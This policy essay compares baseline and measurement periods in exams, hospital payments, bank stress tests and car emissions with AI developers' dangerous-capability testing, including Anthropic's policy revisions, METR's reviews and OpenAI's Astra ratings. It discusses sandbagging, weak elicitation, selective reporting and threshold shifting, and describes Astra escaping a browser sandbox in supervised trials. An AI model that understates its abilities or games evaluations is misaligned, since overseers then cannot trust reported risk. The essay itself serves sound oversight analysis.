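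That answer holds for hospitals at the benchmark but not for weaker ones. A hospital that treated 60% of its heart-attack patients in time during the baseline period and later reached 65%, just below the threshold, would earn 1 improvement point. If it had lowered its baseline to 43%, the same later result would earn 4 points.

Other parts of the scheme discouraged hospitals from deliberately doing badly in a baseline period. The first baseline period ended in March 2010, about a week after the law creating the programme took effect, so hospitals couldn't have distorted it in response to the final rules. Once payments were made every year, results from a baseline year also counted towards payment. A hospital that did badly in 2022 to look better in 2024 would have lost money on its 2022 results. It would also have given patients worse care, and its poor results would have been published.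 CMS checks the accuracy of the records hospitals submit, and hospitals that report only a sample have to follow rules meant to keep the sample representative.

An AI developer would not necessarily face any of these consequences, since a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation harms no patients and loses no customers. But using a past baseline period would work for AI too. A tester can build the baseline from models released before the benchmark was announced, because their developers couldn't have trained them to fail it.

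### Dropping measures that everyone passes

Some measures stop being useful because nearly every hospital does well on them. CMS calls such a measure "topped out" if the results of hospitals at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and the overall spread of results is small. To check the spread, CMS sets aside the top and bottom 5% of hospitals and divides the standard deviation of the rest by their average. This ratio must be below 0.10.

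If hospitals average 97% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is about 0.02, and the measure meets the second condition. If they average 65% with a standard deviation of 13 points, the ratio is 0.20, and the measure still separates good hospitals from poor ones. CMS originally looked only at the percentiles. It added the spread when it noticed that two of the flagged measures had much lower averages than the others, but the same seven measures met both conditions. They included giving aspirin on arrival after a heart attack and advising patients to stop smoking.

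CMS excluded all seven measures from the payment scheme before it began. It worried that hospitals trying to gain the last percentage point would do harm, for example by giving antibiotics to patients without a confirmed diagnosis of pneumonia. It also adopted the definition for choosing measures in later years, but admitted it could not check whether hospitals kept up their performance on the excluded measures.

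An AI company would need to use this ratio carefully. The invented company's three scores of 31%, 38% and 47% give a ratio of about 0.21, so the cyber benchmark passes. But scores of 2%, 3% and 4% give 0.33, which looks even better although the test is far too hard to tell the models apart. A topped-out test also has the opposite implication for an AI company. CMS can measure something else once every hospital gives aspirin, but a company whose models all pass a test of cyber-attack skill needs a harder one.

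### What changed when payment began

The seven measures had topped out while hospitals were still paid only to report their results, so much of the improvement came before payment depended on those results. Publishing the results may have pushed hospitals to improve, or medical practice may have been improving anyway.

Tying payment to quality seems to have added little. *Changes in Hospital Quality Associated with Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (Ryan et al., 2017) compared hospitals in the programme with small rural hospitals that were exempt. Hospitals in the programme did not improve more on clinical care or patients' experience. Of three death rates, only the one for pneumonia fell significantly more than in the exempt hospitals. Small rural hospitals are an imperfect comparison, and 1% or 2% of payments may be too little to change much. Still, an accurate baseline and a punctual start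 didn't guarantee that the payment changes would improve care.

### Stress tests that do not count

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual stress test of large banks. It calculates how much capital, the money that absorbs losses, each bank would lose in a severe recession. A bad result is expensive for a bank because the test helps determine how much capital it must hold.

After several banks failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve announced that it would add exploratory scenarios, according to Patomak Global Partners' *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*. These don't affect capital requirements. The Fed's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2024) describes four of them. In two of them, which applied to all 31 banks in that year's official test, customers moved a fifth of the money in their interest-free accounts into fixed-term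 deposits, which cost banks more. In the other two, which covered the eight largest American banks, financial markets suffered a sudden shock and the five hedge funds that each bank was most exposed to collapsed.

| Scenario in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Deposit shock in a severe recession with high inflation | Capital ratio falls from 12.7% to 10.0% |
| Deposit shock in a moderate recession | Capital ratio falls to 11.6% |
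| Market shocks, including hedge-fund failures | Losses of 1.0–1.2% of risk-weighted assets |

The banks as a group survived every scenario. The more useful finding was that hedge fund failures alone would cost the banks $13 billion to $22 billion. Different funds caused the largest losses in the two market shocks, so a bank that watched only its usual list of funds could miss the dangerous ones. The Fed said supervisors could use this to understand how banks manage their exposure to trading partners.

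The next year, the Federal Reserve's *Exploratory Analysis of Risks to the Banking System* (2025) again tested what would happen if hedge funds failed, and also if other lenders outside the banking system ran into trouble. Large banks had promised such institutions about $2.1 trillion in credit.

Banks had little opportunity to distort these exercises. The Fed did the calculations itself and, in both years, applied the market shocks to positions that banks had held the previous October, four months before it published the scenarios. It published no results for individual banks in 2024, which spared them embarrassment but removed the public pressure that hospitals face.

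Test results can be used politically even when they have no official consequences. *2025 Fed stress test*, published by MFA, a trade group for hedge funds and private lenders, used the 2025 results to argue that the industry posed no systemic risk to banks. It noted that hedge funds accounted for $8 billion of losses, compared with $17 billion from the banks' own trading desks. An AI developer could use a reassuring score from a measurement period in the same way, before anyone knows whether the test works.

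Unlike Medicare's measures, the Fed's exploratory scenarios had no date or condition for becoming binding. The Fed ran them alongside its official test. This approach suits a supervisor who wants to explore many unlikely events without demanding capital for each. It would be a poor model for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which could then stay exploratory indefinitely.

### When a binding stress test stops binding

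The Fed's official stress test still has problems after years of use. The 2025 results depended partly on what banks happened to hold on 11 October 2024. The Federal Reserve (2025) reported that unusual behaviour by clients had left some banks with trading positions that greatly reduced their projected losses. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points in the test, compared with 2.8 a year earlier. The Fed proposed averaging two years of results, which would have made the fall 2.3 points. Averaging reduces the effect of chance timing, but it also halves the immediate effect of a real change.

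In February 2026 the Fed went further and froze banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on its models. It still ran the normally binding test, but only as a measurement. According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026), 32 banks could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses, and the result changed no bank's requirement.

Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the freeze. He argued that it would leave requirements at "outdated levels" instead of reflecting the risks banks now take, as FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports. Another official conceded that banks could rearrange their balance sheets to reduce projected losses if they saw the scenarios in advance, but thought the freeze lessened that danger for the year. The NSA's secret benchmark gives AI developers less chance to prepare in this way,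 but it also prevents the kind of public comment the Fed wanted.

### Many test-takers, slow change and an outside authority

Medicare can use the median because it has so many hospitals. Its baseline for the patient survey came from 3,211 of them, so one hospital that cheats can hardly move the threshold. If five AI developers have models that score 31%, 38%, 47%, 55% and 60%, the median is 47%, and the developer in the middle can lower it to 38% by getting its own score down to 33%. Bank supervisors also work with small numbers. The official test has covered only 22 to 32 banks in recent years, and the Fed relies on its own models and detailed data instead of comparing banks with each other.

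The subjects of these tests also change slowly. England can give teachers three years to get used to an exam because students change little in that time. Medicare can base payments in the 2026 financial year on a comparison of care in 2022 and 2024. Bank portfolios can change faster than schools or hospitals, and the stress test has had more trouble with old or atypical data. But if the invented company's models kept gaining about 3 points a month, they would go from 47% to almost the top of the cyber benchmark in 18 months, before a cycle as long as these had any consequences.

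In all three fields, someone other than the test-taker decides when results count. Ofqual oversees grade boundaries, Congress set the date for hospital payments, and the Fed chooses the scenarios for its stress tests. An outside body can still give in to pressure, as New York did over teachers' evaluations, but a school or hospital can't postpone the consequences just by saying the test isn't ready.

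In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that AI evaluation needs independence and resources to produce meaningful oversight. They describe an AI start-up that offered its product to a prominent law school under a licence forbidding any "test or review". The school negotiated the restriction's removal at the last minute. A hospital seeking Medicare payments could not have asked for such a restriction.

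## How developers' incentives differ from those of testing institutions

An exam authority tests other people, but an AI developer working under its own safety framework often chooses the test, prepares the model that takes it, scores the answers, and sets the threshold. The developer also loses money if the result delays a release, and it can rewrite the framework.

| | School exams in England | Medicare payments | US bank stress tests | A developer's own framework |
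|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the test | Exam boards | CMS | Federal Reserve | Developer |
| Takes the test | Students | Hospitals | Banks | Developer's model |
| Produces the score | Exam boards | CMS, from hospitals' records | Federal Reserve | Developer |
| Sets the threshold | Exam boards, overseen by Ofqual | CMS, by a published formula | Federal Reserve | Developer |
| Pays for a bad result | Students and schools | Hospitals | Banks | Developer |
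| Can change the rules | Ofqual | Congress and CMS | Federal Reserve | Developer |

Outsiders sometimes write the tests or set the thresholds. Outside virologists wrote the questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, and the NSA sets the threshold for the US government's cyber benchmark. Developers have good reasons to run tests themselves, since their engineers know the model best and can test it months before an outsider sees it. But under most frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

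This arrangement distorts decisions even if everyone is honest, because missing a real danger and raising a false alarm hurt different people. Suppose a miss does society 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, so that acting makes sense once the danger is about 5% probable. The developer bears all the harm of a false alarm, through lost sales, but perhaps only a tenth of the harm of a miss, since most of the victims are strangers. For the developer, a miss is therefore only twice as bad as a false alarm, and it will want to wait until the danger is 33% probable. A testing agency has the opposite bias. If it feels all of the harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm, it will want to act at 0.5%.

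### The ratchet effect

A measurement period also gives whoever takes the test a reason to distort the results if those results will be used to set a later standard. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat its quota got a higher one the next year, so a manager who could make 110 tractors against a quota of 100 learned to make only 101.

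The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, the planner moves the quota part of the way towards the latest output:

next quota = old quota + λ × (output − old quota)

The manager earns a bonus for each tractor above the quota. One extra tractor this year earns one bonus but raises every later quota a little. If the manager values each year's bonuses at δ times those of the year before, the later losses add up to

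δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

bonuses. With λ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the loss is 0.82 of a bonus, so the manager keeps only 18% of the reward for doing better. If the planner ignores the factory's past output, λ is 0 and the manager keeps all of it. The loss also vanishes for a manager who expects to leave before the next quota. AI developers expect to be tested for years, so they have every reason to think about the next threshold.

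### How carmakers could have loosened their own targets

European carmakers faced this temptation during what was effectively a measurement period. In 2017 the European Union began to phase in a new laboratory test of cars' carbon dioxide emissions. Until the end of 2020, regulators still judged carmakers against limits based on the old test. But the targets for 2025 and 2030 were to be percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline measured with the new test. A high value on the new test therefore did a carmaker little harm at first and would make the later targets easier to meet.

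In July 2018 the European Commission reported that the values carmakers declared were on average 4.5% higher than those measured in the tests, and up to 13% higher in some cases. It also found signs that some cars had been tested with a depleted battery or with the stop-start function switched off, which made the engine burn more fuel than necessary.

The 2025 target for cars was a 15% cut. If a fleet really emits 100 grams per kilometre, the target should be 85. If the carmakers declare 104.5, the target becomes 88.8, and the real cut shrinks to about 11%. If they declare 113, the target becomes 96, and the real cut is only 4%.

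Caution could explain part of the gap, since cars that leave the factory are not supposed to emit more than the declared value, but it doesn't explain a flat battery. In response, the EU adopted rules in December 2018 that tightened the test conditions and the reporting of test data, and a 2019 regulation on emission targets calculated the starting point from measured values instead of declared ones. The legislators needed both changes because a measured value is no better than a declared one if the battery was flat during the measurement.

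The Commission caught the problem because it had two measurements for the same car. An AI model usually has only its developer's score, and weak elicitation distorts that score as the flat battery distorted the car's test result. An outsider can detect the distortion only by testing the model again.

### Which way an AI developer gains

Carmakers wanted a bad result in the baseline year, while teachers under pressure want good results, which leads to inflated school scores. Whether an AI developer benefits from a high or low score depends on how the rule uses it.

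| How the rule uses the score | What helps the developer |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold for a dangerous capability | A low score for the new model |
| Comparison with models already on sale | High scores for the old models and a low one for the new model |
| Comparison with human experts | High scores for the experts |
| Alert threshold based on past growth | Slow growth, so high early scores and low later ones |
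| Public ranking of performance | A high score for the new model |

Weak elicitation is the easiest way for a company to get a low score. It can stop the engineering work after a day instead of a month, without falsifying anything. Managers with a release date in mind may do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Careless and dishonest tests leave much the same record, so outsiders can rarely prove which kind they are looking at. In both cases the score understates what the model can do, as it does when the model itself sandbags.

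A developer can distort growth-based alerts in a less obvious way, by raising the score of an older model. If the invented company had worked harder on its oldest model and raised its score from 31% to 37%, the apparent gain over six months would be 10 points instead of 16. With tests every six months, the alert threshold would be 6 points higher.

A company can also set the threshold just above the score it expects from its next model. Suppose internal runs suggest that this model will score about 63%. The five panellists who estimated the danger level averaged 62%, but the three with the highest estimates averaged 66%. If the company had invited only those three, the model would score below the threshold, even though each panellist gave an honest opinion.

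### Selective reporting on a chatbot leaderboard

On performance tests, developers have an incentive to score high, and there is better evidence that this distorts results. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

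Publishing only the best score from many versions of a model raises the result even if the versions are equally good. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069. The gap came from chance, but a company could have published the higher figure. The same few companies also collected far more data from users' votes, which they could use to train models for the Arena's style of question. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%.

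Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies. The Arena's operators replied that it isn't unfair when one provider chooses to submit more versions than another. Even if that's true, a reader who sees one score can't tell that 26 others exist.

If a model's score on the cyber benchmark varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 10 runs will be 4.6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 6 points too high. A developer that reported the lowest of 10 runs on a dangerous-capability evaluation with the same variation would report a score 4.6 points too low on average. That would use up most of the 5.8-point margin the invented company had left for error.

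### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its models reached the next capability level before the required safeguards were ready. As GovAI notes, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the commitment to pause as binding.

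Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals instead, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover some unreleased models and explain why the company went ahead with development and deployment.

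Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason for it. The safeguards for the next levels included security against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in time only by halting development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold for one of those levels would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in it. He said he had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

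Karnofsky contrasted this with the level below, where the required defences against jailbreaks were difficult but achievable. There, the policy got people across the company to build protections he believes they would otherwise have neglected. On his account, a consequence improves behaviour when staff can meet the requirement and otherwise distorts the measurement. He also expected risk assessments to become more honest once a bad conclusion no longer carried an excessive penalty.

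### What the critics say Anthropic lost

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders can only trust the company. He also repeats another critic's point that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, this counts against voluntary self-governance altogether.

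GovAI's reviewers started out negative and became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They argue that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the footnote, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

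Karnofsky describes the pressure persuasively, and people inside companies rarely admit to it. His account is weaker as an argument for removing the consequence. The pressure existed because the people who made a finding would also suffer from it, and Anthropic could have relieved it by having someone else make the finding. The company replies that no well-established organisations exist for broad outside review, though GovAI notes that a promise to use such reviewers would help create them.

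The timing of one change also shows how hard it is to judge a revision from outside. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. A model crosses the new threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used that description for the level above.

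This looks like a company changing a threshold so that its next model would not cross it, but the change may have been innocent. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. It had already voluntarily published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6, so the change saved it little work at the time. If an outside body had made the same change, the question of self-interest would not have arisen.

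### Whether the reports became franker

Karnofsky's prediction can be checked against what Anthropic has published since. In its August 2026 report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also admitted to a serious lapse. The filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

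Both disclosures support Karnofsky's view, because a company facing a mandatory pause would have had more reason to keep quiet. But most of the lapse happened under the old policy, which supposedly made such protections compulsory yet did not lead anyone to check that the filters were on.

In May, METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published an updated version alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

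### METR's reviews of the August report

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's judgement on the new misalignment rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

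If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the argument that models are safe gets weaker with each new model, and a developer's incentive to measure ability generously or strictly matters more.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Under these terms, though, readers see only the reviews that a company allows to be published, much as Arena visitors saw only the scores that companies chose to publish.

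METR got much deeper access for a second project. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

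These findings bear on Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A twofold speed-up seems to match the threshold, but the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, while the threshold refers to progress from 2018 to 2024.

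Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't settle the matter. METR could at least say that evidence had been redacted and describe what kind. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In comments reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also favours the company, so someone without a stake should decide what to redact. McCandlish promised a separate report on how well Anthropic is following its own policy, but there too the company would be judging itself.

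### What pulls the other way

Reputation is one of several pressures that push developers towards honest testing, because customers and recruits care whether a company keeps its word. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's safety message, including the new policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Reputation has the most influence on conduct that outsiders can see, and they can see a delayed release more easily than a month of missing elicitation work.

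How well legal liability deters cheating depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose weak elicitation lets a company avoid a delay that would cost it $50 million, and a company that is caught loses that saving and pays a fine. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At that level, cheating is profitable unless the chance of detection is above 98%. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and a detection rate of just over 3% would be enough to deter it.

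Liability can also backfire, because a law that punishes a company for breaking its own published framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and Calvin complains that this framework has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models.

Employees can see problems that outsiders can't. Anthropic lets them flag possible breaches of its policy anonymously and shares unredacted Risk Reports with much of its workforce. Some employees respond to problems by leaving. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that the companies building this technology weren't being nearly careful enough. A resignation draws attention, but it also removes a careful person from the next round of tests. Employees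 who own shares also lose money when a release is delayed.

Boards can act before a release, as OpenAI's did when its safety committee twice asked for a delay. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of Risk Reports, and the reviewers the company picks need its approval. This takes one of the roles in the table away from management. The trust still depends on management for most of its information, though the policy now requires regular briefings.

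### The faults of testing institutions

Outside testing institutions also have distorted incentives. Because delays don't hurt them, they may demand more caution than the danger justifies. But in practice many are too lenient, because a disrupted launch or a failed cohort of students draws immediate complaints, while a missed problem may never be discovered. New York's retreat on teacher evaluations fits that pattern.

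Political decisions can also change what a tester publishes. For example, the White House had CAISI pause its public reports. While a company can ignore its own safety staff, a government can stop an agency from giving the public information it would otherwise have received.

Testing institutions also have a stake in their tests. People who have spent years building a benchmark have careers and budgets tied to it, and a long series of scores loses its value when the test changes. Ofqual may have been right to refuse to regrade the June 2012 English papers, but it wasn't a neutral judge of a complaint about its own exam system.

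Testing institutions can also depend on the organisations they serve or assess for money or access. English exam boards compete for schools' fees, which gives them a reason not to seem harsh. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does receive model access and free usage from the companies it assesses. A company that dislikes a review can refuse access next time. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports anyway, but an evaluator with fewer donors might be more careful about giving offence.

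### Matching remedies to distortions

Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a company from moving it after seeing a score, unless the company can amend its policy at will. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. It publishes a log of every change, which lets others ask why a threshold moved, but a company can still benefit from moving a threshold unless the model already under test must be judged against the old one. Neither measure helps if the company set the original threshold too high or got a low score through weak elicitation.

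Because of the ratchet effect, an independent body should set the baselines. If that body tests older public models and recruits the human experts, a developer's conduct during the measurement period has much less influence on the standard it will later face. In Weitzman's terms, this brings λ close to 0. Because there are only a handful of developers, their models would still make up much of any baseline, so the independent body also has to do its own elicitation. Otherwise it would repeat the EU's original mistake of relying on values that the tested companies had declared.

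Preventing selective reporting requires a register of every run. Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena limit the number of private versions companies can test and stop them from withdrawing scores after submission. A register held by an outsider would similarly limit selective reporting of dangerous-capability evaluations. A developer could still practice on the scored tasks on its own computers and register only the final attempt, unless the outsider keeps those tasks private.

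Audits are the natural remedy for weak elicitation, but only if the company doesn't choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit when 59% actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

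Factory smoke is easier to measure than a model's hidden ability, so the gains might be smaller for AI. Anthropic's trust partly fixes one of the old system's faults by approving the choice of reviewers, and METR removes another by refusing payment. A check on the auditor is still missing. A second team could provide one by retesting a random sample of models with more time, and a large gap between the two scores would reveal weak work by either the developer or the first auditor.

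Lighter consequences address the pressure that Karnofsky described. The first finding that a model has crossed a threshold could trigger an outside review and closer monitoring, with a pause only if the review confirms serious danger. Staff would then have less to fear from an uncertain result. But a dangerous model would stay in use longer, so this remedy suits early alerts better than final thresholds.

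These measures leave developers afraid of falling behind. Only a rule that binds every serious competitor removes that fear, because a company loses far less by delaying when its rivals face the same test. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. GovAI responds that a company that believes this should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

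## Acting before a test has been calibrated

A company that doesn't yet understand the results of an unfamiliar test can still apply safeguards as soon as it can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, then relax them if later evidence shows they weren't necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both took this approach for biological weapons in 2025, and OpenAI took it again for cyber-attacks in August 2026.

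A company can switch off an unnecessary filter, but it can't undo an attack. If missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm, a small probability of danger is enough to justify acting. When test results are unclear, a precautionary rule keeps the safeguards on until whoever wants to remove them produces the evidence, whereas a measurement period leaves the model unrestricted.

Much of the burden falls on honest users. Suppose a filter for dangerous biology questions checks 10 million requests a day, and 10 of them come from people planning an attack. If the filter catches 9 of the 10 and blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it stops about 10,000 harmless requests a day along with the 9 dangerous ones. Most of the people it blocks will be students and researchers.

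The company also has less reason to finish measuring once the safeguards are running. An expensive trial can show that they were necessary, which changes nothing, or that they weren't, in which case removing them will look reckless to critics. Few managers will pay for that trial, so a temporary precaution can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Before it had results for its next most advanced model, Anthropic decided to give that model stronger protections whether or not it had established a need for them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was well below the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but had improved on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it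 expected the first version to need repairs.

A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and expert red-teamers found its behaviour more worrying. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. This evidence did not establish that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, and Anthropic was still studying that question at release. It noted that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it.

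Anthropic did not treat every new model this way. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved only modestly, and the company judged that it did not approach the threshold. In practice, "cannot rule out" required a clear jump over the previous model and supporting observations from experts. The standard was therefore much narrower than the phrase suggests, and more usable for a company with a new benchmark.

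The safeguards used separate language models to check requests and answers in real time and block a small class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic expected some false positives and a moderate rise in computing costs. It also made the model's weights harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

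Anthropic reserved the right to return to weaker protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it doesn't appear to have done so. A laboratory trial it later supported gave ambiguous results, and there was apparently no clear finding that the model had needed the stronger protections. The company's 2026 policy nonetheless turned this precaution for one model into a standing rule that applies regardless of what competitors do.

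### OpenAI's biology rating in 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach the High level. It thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on models below that level, including o3, and had used that time to fix problems in its human review process. Starting early in effect gave OpenAI a measurement period for the safeguards.

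The next month OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended the decision as an example for other developers.

More than a year later, OpenAI still hadn't settled the question. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. For three of them, OpenAI set the warning score at the level of an expert who outscores about 80% of other experts. For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answers.

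| Test | Warning score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the warning score and still treats the model as High "precautionarily". It says laboratory trials with people may change this conclusion. It may also retire two of those three tests because they seem saturated, which would leave one test above its warning score and one below.

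The tacit-knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra refused or only partly answered some of the 60 questions, and OpenAI counts these as correct to get an upper bound, which raises the score by 27 points, the equivalent of 16 questions. Training a model to refuse therefore makes its ability harder to measure, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. For the higher, Critical level, OpenAI avoids much of this problem by testing a version of the model without the refusals.

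### Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster decision. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

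| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Determined that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, OpenAI paused some work on Astra for two weeks. Training and tests that met the new rules continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

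Public benchmarks were only a partial guide to Astra's ability. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. But on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this set, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

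Trials on real software were more decisive. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised only for safety and to check the results. In 29 hours it broke out of the protected area of a widely used browser, though that build lacked some of the usual defences. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. Together, these trials took at most 53 hours of running time, and they came much closer to what the written threshold describes than a benchmark score could.

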